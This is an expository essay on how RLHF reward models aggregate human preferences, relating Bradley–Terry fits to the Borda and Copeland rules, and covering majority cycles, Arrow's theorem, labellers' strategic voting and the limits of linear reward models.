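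Demoting divisive options seems right if they are insults that half the public finds funny, but if they are frank answers that half the public finds very useful, the assistant becomes worse for those people. Halpern and colleagues report the standard criticism that broad but lukewarm acceptance can give bland options an advantage over distinctive ones. Since training favours high-scoring responses, an assistant could become bland even if a bland answer would be few people's first choice.

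### Gains from insincere votes

The same dependence on other options gives people a reason to vote insincerely. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite Michael Dummett's work on how voters can gain from misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, and point out that the same applies to people who compare AI responses.

In the illustration with the clumsy rewording, people who prefer A can win by pretending to prefer C to B. Each such vote lowers B's average without affecting A's. B loses its lead once more than a third of A's supporters (20% of the public) do this. If all of them do it, the Borda scores become 0.60 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.40 for B. A comes first, as the majority wanted, but C ranks above B even though everyone really prefers B to C. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to favour clumsy wording.

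People who prefer B have no such tactic, because they already put A last, but they could still gain by adding options. On All Our Ideas, for example, a supporter of one statement could raise its score by submitting several weak versions of it and then voting honestly. Removing duplicates, as the organisers of the American survey did, gives some protection, but a weak paraphrase is harder to spot than a copy. Procaccia and colleagues mention deliberate manipulation as a reason to want robustness to near-duplicates.

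Insincere voting is probably a small problem among paid labellers, who each see a few pairs and don't know which responses are close rivals. It is more plausible when a company announces that public votes will shape its assistant's behaviour on a political topic, since organised groups could then gain by agreeing on how to vote.

### Taking a majority vote on each pair first

A developer can stop the fit from reversing clear majorities by recording only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the training data then records one win for A and none for B. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the fit then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. This follows from the earlier derivation, because when every share is 0 or 1, a response's total share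 of the votes is the number of contests it has won.

Only a Condorcet winner wins all its contests, so it always comes first. In the illustration, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none. A stays first no matter how many clumsy versions of B the developer adds. The developer needs the penalty on large scores here because A never loses.

Near-duplicates can still matter when no response beats all the others. In the population that Procaccia and colleagues describe, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so each response wins one contest and all three tie. Adding a copy of c gives b a second win and puts it first.

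The Copeland rule also discards the size of each majority, so a 51% win counts as much as a unanimous one. In the illustration, A, B and C would keep the same scores even if everybody preferred A to B and B to C. A developer who trained an assistant on those scores would have no record that 40% of the public ranked the argued answer last. Borda at least lets a large minority reduce a response's score. Which rule is better depends on whether the developer cares more about respecting majorities or about finding widely acceptable answers.

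Accounts of current practice differ on how often developers apply the Copeland rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Xiao and colleagues report that only one person labels each pair, because a second would double the cost. With one vote per pair, every share is 0 or 1, so the standard fit and the majority-first fit give the same result. Xiao and colleagues argue that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating many of the criteria that voting theorists recommend.

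This explanation has a weakness when the public is divided, because the majority on a pair with only one vote is one person's opinion. The theorem guarantees that the fit finds the Condorcet winner among the recorded votes, which may not be the public's. Suppose three people chosen at random each label a different pair from the illustration. B is certain to beat C, so B comes first whenever it also beats A, which happens 40% of the time. A beats both of the others only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). In the remaining 24%, the three votes form a cycle and all the responses tie. So A, the public's Condorcet winner, comes first less often than B.

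Across many such draws, B averages 1.4 wins, A 1.2 and C 0.4, which is again the Borda order. A reward model learns from many prompts, and if the same kind of choice recurs, it will partly average over the individual labellers. Single labels may therefore still produce a ranking close to Borda, even though they seemed to avoid that rule.

The result changes if one person judges all the responses to a prompt. Xiao and colleagues quote an account by OpenAI researchers in which labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time. If the labeller's ranking is the only one for that prompt, the fit reproduces it, and A comes first 60% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of single labels "largely incidental". They warn that developers who start collecting several votes per pair may need to take the majority vote for each pair before fitting to keep that behaviour.

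The majority in a small sample can differ from the majority in the public. If the true split is 60/40, a majority of three randomly chosen labellers will back the more popular response 65% of the time. With seventeen, about the average number of people who contributed to each prompt in OpenAI's CoVal dataset, this rises to 80%. Reducing the votes to a majority before fitting turns each of these sampling mistakes into a full win for the less popular response, whereas fitting the individual votes would record only a narrow lead.

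## Majority cycles and the failure of transitivity

Majority preferences form a cycle when most people prefer response A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No ranking can then agree with all three majorities, because most people prefer another response to whichever one it puts first. This can happen even when each person has a consistent order of preference.

The standard example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) restates it for AI responses. One third of people rank the responses A, B, C, one third B, C, A, and one third C, A, B. Majorities of two to one therefore put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

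Each response wins exactly half of its votes overall, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% share for every pair. A developer who looked only at the scores would think that people had no preference among the responses, although two thirds of them agree about each pair. Training on equal scores leaves the odds between the responses unchanged from the reference model. In practice, the fitted scores would differ a little by chance. With 100 votes on each pair, a gap of 0.15 between two scores would be common, and training with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds between those two responses by about 4.5.

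### A cycle among unequal groups

The groups don't have to be the same size. In the first profile earlier, 40% of people ordered the responses A, B, C, 35% ordered them B, C, A, and 25% ordered them C, B, A, and the majorities formed a single ranking with B on top. Suppose the smallest group swaps its last two choices and orders the responses C, A, B. In the basic-income example, A argues a position, B gives a balanced account and C declines to answer. The smallest group would then hold the perhaps unusual but coherent view that an assistant should stay out of politics, but that if it does answer, it should argue a position instead of offering false balance.

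The swap creates a cycle. The fitted scores are 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and -0.20 for C.

| Pair (illustration) | Share of votes | Share under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The fit ranks the three B, A, C, although 65% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer C to A. The order A, B, C would have contradicted only the smallest of the three majorities. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained assistant would give the balanced account in about 65% of conversations, the argued answer in 33% and the refusal in 2%. With β at 0.01, it would give the balanced account almost every time.

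Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting doesn't help here, because each response wins one contest and all three tie.

### Circular choices by one person

A single person can also have cyclic preferences, for a different reason. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but distrusts small differences in test scores. The employer picks the applicant with the higher IQ if the gap is more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and those with higher IQs have less experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but the third to the first because of the four-point gap in IQ. Someone comparing AI responses could do the same by choosing the more accurate one when the difference in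 accuracy is obvious and the shorter one when it isn't.

Tversky tested this with gambles that offered prizes from $4.00 to $5.00. The larger the prize, the lower the chance of winning it. The chances appeared only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed likely to make cyclic choices. Over five weekly sessions, each student compared every pair of gambles 20 times. Six students' majority choices formed a cycle, and a statistical test rejected transitivity for five. They tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles were similar and the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences had satisfied it.

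Because Tversky screened the participants, the experiment can show that such patterns occur but not how common they are, and he did not claim otherwise. The pattern also depended on the exact gambles used. Among 36 new students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when the chances of winning were further apart.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute whether these choices show circular preferences. They imagine a dissertation adviser who meets a student three times a week and always picks the nearer of two meeting places. She teaches in a different building each day, so her order of the three places, from nearest to farthest, is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. These are the same orders as those of Condorcet's three groups. Over many meetings she chooses A over B two thirds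 of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, even though her choices are consistent within each day.

Anyone with a consistent order can accept at most two of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". If every answer reflects a consistent order, the shares of answers accepting each statement can therefore add up to at most 200%, whether the answers come from one person on different days or from different people. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that this limit was broken only about as often as chance would allow. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task and report that many individuals had circular majorities among their choices, as a model of their decision process predicted. The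 two findings are compatible because choices can have circular majorities without breaking the limit, as the adviser's do. How often anyone holds a circular preference at a single moment remains uncertain.

In both cyclic profiles above, the three majority shares add up to exactly 200%, the most that consistent voters can produce. So the smallest majority in a three-way cycle can't exceed two thirds unless some voters are inconsistent or different groups voted on different pairs. Developers can rule out cycles within one person's preferences by asking people for rankings, as OpenAI did, so any cycle that remains must come from combining different people's rankings.

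### An exact test of whether scores can fit

Votes can fail to fit a set of scores even when there is no cycle. The exact test uses log-odds. The log-odds of a vote share p are log(p/(1 - p)), which is the score gap that the Bradley–Terry model needs to predict that share. Around any three responses, the gaps have to cancel out:

(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0

Scores can therefore reproduce the three shares only if

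log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0

If every triangle of responses passes this test and no vote is unanimous, there are scores that reproduce every share exactly. One response gets a score of zero, and every other response gets its log-odds against that one. Because every triangle passes the test, the differences between these scores also match the log-odds for the remaining pairs.

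| Profile (illustration) | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum of log-odds | Majority cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.08 | Yes |
| 40/35/25, smallest group C, A, B | 65% | 75% | 60% | 2.12 | Yes |
| 40/35/25, smallest group C, B, A | 40% | 75% | 60% | 1.10 | No |
| Shares that scores can match | 60% | 60% | 31% | 0 | No |

Every cycle fails the test because all three shares are above 50%, which makes all three log-odds positive. The third profile also fails, although its majorities form the ranking B, C, A. A profile passes only if its majorities have the right sizes as well as the right directions. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, scores can fit only if 69% prefer A to C. A share of 55% or 85% would give the same ranking, but no scores would fit.

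Real vote counts almost never give a sum of exactly zero. With 100 separate votes on each pair, chance alone typically moves the sum by 0.35 to 0.4, so a sum of 1.10 would be good evidence of a misfit, while chance could easily produce a sum of 0.3.

Liu and colleagues use a weaker test than an exact fit. They count a reward model as capturing people's preferences if it gives the higher score to whichever response a majority prefers. When there are no ties, they prove that such scores exist if and only if there is no majority cycle. The third profile passes this weaker test. But even when such scores exist, a Bradley–Terry fit may not find them. In the earlier example of the clumsy rewording, the majorities formed a ranking with A first, but the fit put B first.

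Developers only need to check for cycles among three responses at a time, because any longer cycle contains a three-way one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

### Arrow's theorem

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by combining the votes in a better way. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method has to give something up. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, state the theorem for at least two voters and at least three options. No rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

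- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter ranks A above B, the result does too.
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter's preferences always decide the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.

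Majority voting on each pair satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except social ordering, which it violates whenever the majority preferences form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry ranking always satisfies social ordering because it ranks options by numerical scores. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the fit ranks by Borda score, so it also handles any profile of preferences, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

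In the second cyclic profile, 65% of people prefer A to B, but the fit puts B first. If everyone moves C to the bottom of their list, A's average share of the vote becomes 82.5% and B's becomes 67.5%. The fit then puts A first, even though nobody has changed how they order A and B.

Arrow's theorem shows that a rule must fail for some set of rankings, but not how badly or how often. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) measured the failures in 1,070 Scottish local elections by removing one candidate at a time and checking how far the order of the others changed. Of the five rules tested, Borda most often gave the most stable ranking. In one ward in Renfrewshire, removing a candidate moved the Borda ranking an average of 7% of the way to a complete reversal, compared with 27% for the single transferable vote, the method Scotland uses. This is encouraging,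 but it may not carry over to AI responses, which can include several inferior versions of the same response, because elections don't usually have candidates who are that similar.

Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from the theorem that direct public input is untenable, because the conditions worth having depend on the decision. An assistant's developer has to decide whether it is worse to have no ranking for some prompts or a ranking that depends on which other responses happened to be in the survey.

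### Maskin's case for a weaker condition

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2025) argues that the second drawback is smaller than it looks. He considers independence too strict because it prevents a rule from taking account of how strongly people feel. He accepts that the condition is useful in elections, where it rules out spoilers, candidates who split a similar candidate's support, making that candidate lose. But in a 2024 draft of the paper, he argues that a weaker condition is enough to prevent this.

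The weaker condition lets the collective order of A and B depend on how each voter orders them and how many other candidates the voter places between them. Gendler (2024) explains in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* that a larger number in between is some indication of how strong the voter's preference is. If a third candidate moves from below both A and B to above both on some ballots, neither factor changes, so the collective order of A and B stays the same.

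In the second cyclic profile, the 65% who prefer A to B all rank A directly above B, while the 35% who prefer B to A all rank C between them. If each step down the list counts as one point, A gets 65 points from its supporters and B gets 70 from its own (35 × 2). On Maskin's view, B's lead reflects a minority's stronger preferences, which a rule may reasonably take into account.

Maskin proves that the Borda rule is the only one that satisfies the weaker condition and several others that almost all voting rules meet. According to *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024), his result assumes a continuum of voters, an idealisation of a very large electorate. Gendler constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy the weaker condition and other sensible requirements but are far from Borda. For more than three candidates, however, *Good election rules with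 more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version of Maskin's result for a finite number of voters, provided the rule treats them all alike. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) notes that Hansson had already proposed the weaker condition under another name.

Maskin's argument is less convincing for AI responses than for elections, because the number of options between A and B measures strength of feeling only if the list covers the possibilities reasonably evenly. In the example with the clumsy rewording, 40% of people placed C between B and A, but only because the developer had added a worse copy of B. Counting this way, B gets 80 points and A gets 60, although nobody feels more strongly than before. The weaker condition guards against a similar candidate taking support away, but it still allows a worse copy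 to help the response it resembles.

### Opinions that fit on a line

Another way round Arrow's theorem is to give up universal domain. A rule need not work for every possible combination of rankings if people's actual opinions follow a pattern. The best-known pattern is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. Opinions are single-peaked if all the options can be arranged along a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

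Majorities can't form a cycle when opinions are single-peaked. Suppose an odd number of people are ordered by where their favourite options fall on the line. The middle person's favourite beats any option to its left, because the middle person and everyone after them in the order prefer it, and they are more than half. The same argument works for options to its right, so the middle person's favourite beats every other option. Removing the winner and repeating the argument gives the rest of the ranking.

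With three options, opinions are single-peaked exactly when some option is nobody's last choice, and that option goes in the middle of the line. In the 40/35/25 profile without a cycle, nobody ranks the balanced account last. If the smallest group ranks it last instead, every response is someone's last choice, so no ordering of the responses along a line makes the opinions single-peaked.

A few people with an unusual order don't necessarily create a cycle. Starting from the second cyclic profile, if more than 15% of the public switch from C, A, B back to C, B, A, most people prefer B to A and the cycle disappears, even though up to 10% of the public keep the order C, A, B.

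Single-peaked opinions guarantee that the majorities form a ranking, but a Bradley–Terry fit may still produce a different one. In the example with the clumsy rewording, opinions are single-peaked because nobody puts B last, yet the fit ranks B above A even though a majority prefers A. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* finds more generally that Borda satisfies independence only for much narrower sets of opinions than those that make majority voting work.

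Answers about basic income differ in length, tone and whether they answer the question at all, as well as in how far they support the policy. If they differed only in support, they might fit on a single line. But someone who wants a short answer and someone who wants a neutral one may have no common line on which to place them, so majority cycles are possible.

### How common cycles are

The classical estimate assumes that each voter picks an order at random, with all orders equally likely. Theorists call this assumption impartial culture. With three voters and three options, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of orders. A cycle occurs only if the voters hold the three orders in Condorcet's example or their three reversals, which happens in 12 combinations, or 5.6%. With more voters (keeping the number odd), the chance rises towards

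1/4 - (3/(2π)) × arcsin(1/3) = 8.8%

Liu and colleagues instead simulated publics by drawing at random the share of people who held each of the six orders. About 6% of these publics had a cycle.

These figures are useful for comparison, but they don't predict how a real public would vote. If 1,000 people chose at random, the majority on each pair would typically be within two points of 50%, so a cycle would be hard to tell from a three-way tie. A real public might have no cycles because its opinions are roughly single-peaked, or a cycle with large majorities because it contains three groups like Condorcet's.

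The chance of a cycle also depends on the number of responses. For n responses and at least three labellers, Liu and colleagues prove that under impartial culture

chance of at least one cycle ≥ 1 - c_1 × exp(-c_2 × n)

where c_1 and c_2 are positive constants. The chance approaches certainty as the number of responses grows, even if there are only three labellers. A simple argument shows why. Divide 300 responses into 100 separate groups of three. With three random voters, each group has a 5.6% chance of containing a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that none of them does is only 0.3%.

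Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response i has a weight λ_i within fixed bounds. A labeller builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses, with probability proportional to its weight. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model is very unlikely to capture human preferences accurately.

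That conclusion goes further than the theorem supports. In the Luce model, the chance that a labeller prefers i to j is λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithms of the weights as scores. A set of scores therefore perfectly fits the public from which the labellers are drawn. The cycles appear because a panel of fixed size is a sample of that public. For any given list of responses with different weights, a large enough panel would make cycles very unlikely. The result is a good reason to distrust majorities among a few labellers, but it is little evidence about whether a divided public itself has cycles.

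A cycle in a long list may also be harmless. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, but a fourth response beats all three. The fourth also has the highest Borda score, so a Bradley–Terry fit would rank it first. They prove that such an overall winner becomes less likely as responses are added. With three labellers, the chance falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses. These results use the same model and have the same limitation.

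Cycles occur in some real opinion data. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, which found one in a poll of Danish voters about their preferred prime minister. But in the Renfrewshire ward that Sana and colleagues examined, the Borda ranking agreed with every majority, so there can't have been a cycle.

OpenAI's rankings of AI responses could be used to count majority cycles directly, but the result would be hard to interpret because so few people ranked the responses to each prompt. If 17 people ranked three responses at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle about 8% of the time, so a rate near 8% would not be evidence of real cycles. Data with one vote per pair would be even less reliable, because three people who each judged a different pair by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

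Cycles among benchmark results are a separate matter, because the "voters" are measurements such as accuracy and speed. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 23 language models by each measurement on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found cycles in 51 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measurements, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Because 23 models form 1,771 groups of three, any of which could contain a cycle, the high figure is less surprising. Averaging the ranks removed the cycles but made the order of existing models depend on which others were included. In 44 subjects, adding a model reversed the order of some existing models.

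### Whether a cycle leaves a popular will

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that the possibility of cycles undermines the idea of a popular will. When the options form a cycle, a majority prefers some other option to whichever one wins, and the result depends on the voting procedure. Riker thought outsiders could rarely be sure that a particular result was free of cycles or manipulation. He valued elections because they let voters remove officials, and he thought their results should not be read as statements of what the people want.

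In the second cyclic profile, the winner depends on the procedure. If people vote first between A and B and the winner then faces C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins, and if they start with A and C, B wins. Methods that use all three votes at once also produce different winners. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, while a method described by Sana and colleagues, which discards the narrowest majorities until the rest form a ranking, ranks A first.

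Gerry Mackie replied to Riker in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He re-examined the historical cases that Riker and others had presented as cycles, including votes in the US Congress before the Civil War, and argued that the evidence for them was poor. He also argued that people's opinions are usually similar enough for reasonable voting methods to give the same or nearly the same result.

Mackie's reply is strong against the claim that cycles are everywhere in politics, but it is less reassuring about AI responses. Parties and legislatures narrow the options before a vote, often to positions along a familiar political spectrum, whereas a language model can produce any number of responses that differ in several ways at once.

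Riker's conclusion is too strong even when there is a cycle. Suppose we add a fourth response, D, which insults the user, to the second profile, and everyone ranks it last. The majorities among A, B and C still form a cycle, but the public has clearly rejected D, and the Bradley–Terry fit would put it last. Only the choice among the other three depends on the method. A developer could report the three majorities and explain the choice, or have the assistant choose each answer by lottery from the three, instead of presenting the top-scoring response as what the public wanted.

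## Scoring responses that nobody has compared

The voting results so far assume that each response has its own score, which the fit can change without affecting any other. A reward model can't work that way, because an assistant can produce far more responses than any survey could cover. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model has to generalise from judged responses to new ones, from the survey's prompts to new prompts, and from the people surveyed to the wider public. A reward model scores a new response using features, which are numbers that describe the prompt and the response. The votes determine how much each feature counts.

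In the simplest version, the score is linear. Each of d features f has a weight w, and the score is

r = w_1 × f_1 + w_2 × f_2 + ... + w_d × f_d

The same weights apply to every response, so a vote on one pair shifts the scores of all the others, including those that nobody has seen. Shared weights also make some rankings impossible. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give the example of three responses with values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A positive weight ranks them from highest value to lowest and a negative weight ranks them from lowest to highest, so no weight can produce the other four possible orders. If the feature is length, the medium-length response can never rank first, even if everyone likes it best.

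### How one set of weights can overrule everyone

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) exclude that easy kind of failure by assuming that each person's ranking follows from some set of weights on the same fixed features, and that the developer sees everyone's full ranking. Any one person's weights then give a linear score that respects every unanimous preference. They prove that the fitted score can still rank Y above X when everyone prefers X to Y.

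The result covers the Bradley–Terry fit and many others. It applies to any fit that minimises a convex penalty, provided that some score gap has a lower penalty than a tie. A penalty is convex if it grows at a steady or increasing rate as the score gap moves further in the wrong direction. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof, but the result still holds after correcting it.

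An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a reward model measures how directly an answer about basic income takes a position and how fairly it treats the other side. Two thirds of people care only about directness, and one third only about balance. Response Y is the baseline, with zero on both features, and X is slightly better on both, so everyone prefers X to Y. V is slightly more direct than either but less balanced, and W is far more direct and far less balanced. Every pair gets the same number of votes. The table sets Y's score to zero in both fits.

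| Response (illustration) | Directness | Balance | Score with shared weights | Score with free scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | -0.06 | 1.14 |
| V | 0.2 | -1 | 0.29 | 1.14 |
| W | 5 | -6 | 0.80 | 1.51 |

The fitted weights are -0.24 for directness and -0.33 for balance. Both are negative, although nobody dislikes either quality, because in each of the other five pairs two thirds of people prefer the more direct and less balanced response. V is barely more direct than Y, so the fit needs a negative weight on balance to give V a clear lead. On its own, that weight would put W about 2 points ahead of Y, but a two-thirds majority corresponds to a lead of only 0.69. A negative weight on directness reduces W's lead. X has a little more of both features, so both weights lower its score slightly.

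Giving X the same score as Y would reduce the loss on their own pair by about 0.03 but add about 0.05 across the other five pairs. The fit favours the other pairs over the unanimous one because the unanimous pair's two responses differ so little that even large changes in the weights hardly affect the gap between their scores.

When each response's score is fitted freely, the Bradley–Terry model always ranks X above Y if everyone prefers X to Y. Anyone who ranks Y above a third response must also rank X above it. X therefore does at least as well as Y against every other response and also beats Y directly, so it has the higher Borda score.

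Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the size of the weights to a limited budget. When people disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction is penalised heavily, because it makes somebody's votes very improbable. Disagreement therefore limits how large the weights can be. The comparisons that are most common, or whose responses differ most, have the greatest influence on how the fit divides that limited size among the weights.

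The order of X and Y can matter even if they look like near-duplicates, because two answers with similar features can differ in something important, such as a corrected error. Training also magnifies the gap between them. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the assistant would give Y about 1.8 times as often as X.

Taking a majority vote on each pair first would fix the problem in this illustration, because the majority's order follows directness alone and a linear score can reproduce it. Ge and colleagues prove that this works whenever some linear score matches all the majorities. When none does, any linear method that uses only the direction of each majority will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference, because it treats unanimous and narrow majorities alike.

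They therefore propose a method that treats unanimous preferences as fixed constraints. It fills the ranking from the top. The candidates for each position are the responses that some linear score could place there without breaking a constraint, and the method picks the one with the most majority wins. The result matches the majority ranking when a linear score can produce that ranking. The method works only if some set of weights respects every unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without such weights, it can't fill even the first position.

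### Larger models and better-balanced comparisons

The obvious remedy is a more flexible model. With two features, a linear score can give any three responses that don't lie on a line whatever scores best fit the votes, so the failure requires at least four responses. Adding features or using curved functions of them raises that number.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or when it comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and a suitable limit on the size of its weights. Their polynomial example uses more responses as the degree rises. For degree d it uses d(d + 1) + 2, which is 4 responses for a linear score, 8 for a quadratic one and 112 for degree 10.

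The theorems establish that no fixed size is always safe, but they don't show that a large reward model would fail on ordinary data, because the proofs use responses at carefully chosen positions. Real reward models are also less rigid than the theory assumes. Halpern and colleagues describe fixed features as a convenient special case and note that developers often train the features along with the final weights.

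Unanimity is also rare when many people vote. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each used to rank the responses. A response could then score higher than another that is better on every principle. Halpern and colleagues defend the test for a different reason, arguing that a procedure that can contradict a unanimous preference fails a standard that every ordinary voting rule meets.

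Hollender and Kraiczy's remedy is to change the comparisons but keep the fitting method. Each comparison can be represented as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear fit respects unanimous preferences if the arrows are all the same length and point evenly in every direction. For the Bradley–Terry fit, this is because the fitted weights then point along the average of the directions that individual people favour, so any change that everybody likes raises the score. In the illustration, the weights on directness and balance would be positive and in the ratio two to one, which puts X above Y.

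This remedy can still produce scores that go against the majority. With weights in that ratio, a response's score rises if it becomes one point less direct and three points more balanced, although two thirds of people would object to the change. Balanced comparisons give the minority's wishes weight in proportion to its size, which is a different aim from following the majority.

Real surveys don't produce evenly spread comparisons, but developers can come closer by giving some votes more weight. In the illustration, tripling the weight of the votes on X against Y is enough to put X ahead. If X were ten times closer to Y, the votes on that pair would need about twenty times the weight of the others. Hollender and Kraiczy recommend studying this kind of reweighting, but their proof covers only the ideal case. With hundreds of features, a survey would need an enormous number of comparisons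 to cover every direction, so reweighting can probably reduce the problem but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it.

### How often fitted scores reverse agreed preferences

Nasipuri and colleagues measured the failure on statements about contested topics, using data from experiments with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing a question. They sampled 500 groups of five people who had each ranked four statements, described each statement with 768 features and fitted linear scores. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.71% of those on which only a majority did.

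They compared it with a method that gives each statement its own correction on top of the linear score. The method searches for the smallest corrections that make the scores agree with the unanimous pairs and with as many majority pairs as cycles allow. Nobody has voted on a new response, so it has no correction and only the shared weights can score it. The best version therefore adds a penalty whenever the weights alone get a pair wrong. Its weights reversed 0.44% of the unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the majority pairs.

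Both methods used the same features, and a linear score could have avoided most of the Bradley–Terry fit's reversals, so those reversals came from the way the fit trades comparisons off against each other. This is consistent with Hollender and Kraiczy's analogy to a limited budget, and suggests that the problem with unanimous pairs is real but uncommon.

The larger difference, on majority pairs, is harder to interpret. If the public splits 60/40 on a pair, most members of a random group of five will prefer the less popular statement about 32% of the time. A method that reproduces nearly every three-to-two vote will therefore reproduce many results that depend on who happened to be in the group, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit gives such votes little influence. The experiment counts reversals among the votes used for fitting. Predicting votes on statements left out of the fit would be a better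 test of a method meant to score new responses.

### Information lost and disagreement left over

A poor fit can mean that the features are too coarse or that people's preferences don't fit on a single scale. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate the two. They start from the excess loss, which is the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor that knows the true vote share for every pair. For each pair, let p be the true share, q the share that the scores imply, and m the average true share over all pairs that look the same to the model. Then

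excess loss = average of D(p, m) + average of D(m, q)

where D(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 - a) × log((1 - a)/(1 - b)). D measures how badly b predicts a, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Dong and colleagues call the first term the embedding loss, because it comes from responses that the features fail to tell apart. They call the second the agreement cost, because it comes from vote shares that the scores don't reproduce.

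Their example has three responses with the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the votes form the same cycle of two-to-one majorities as Condorcet's three equal groups. A model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third responses the same score, so it predicts an even split between them. Adding the second feature lets the model distinguish all three responses, but no scores can match the votes because they fail the triangle test for cycles. The table gives the average loss per pair with the best available scores.

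| Features the model sees (illustration) | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The second feature shows the disagreement but does not help the model predict it. Some agreement cost can remain even without a cycle. In the first 40/35/25 profile, for example, the best scores leave about 0.015 per pair.

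Dong and colleagues prove that as features become finer, a lower limit on the embedding loss falls while a lower limit on the agreement cost rises. They conclude that the best number of features depends on the data, and that very coarse and very fine features can both work poorly. The same split applies to direct preference optimization, even though it skips the separate reward model.

The tests used simulated votes and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human preferences between chatbots' replies). For the real datasets, a pretrained language model supplied the features. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

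The theory implies that one term falls and the other rises, but not that their total is lowest at an intermediate number of features. If a finer set of features keeps every distinction that a coarser one made, every score available before is still available, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. A higher total with more features must then have another cause, such as a fit that stopped before reaching the best scores. Developers may still have good reason to limit features when votes are scarce, because a flexible model can fit the noise in a small sample. This problem, known as overfitting, would arise even if everyone agreed.

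The split is more useful for diagnosing whether better features will help. They will if most of the loss is embedding loss. If most of it is agreement cost, they will only show more precisely where people disagree, and the developer has to decide what to do about that disagreement.

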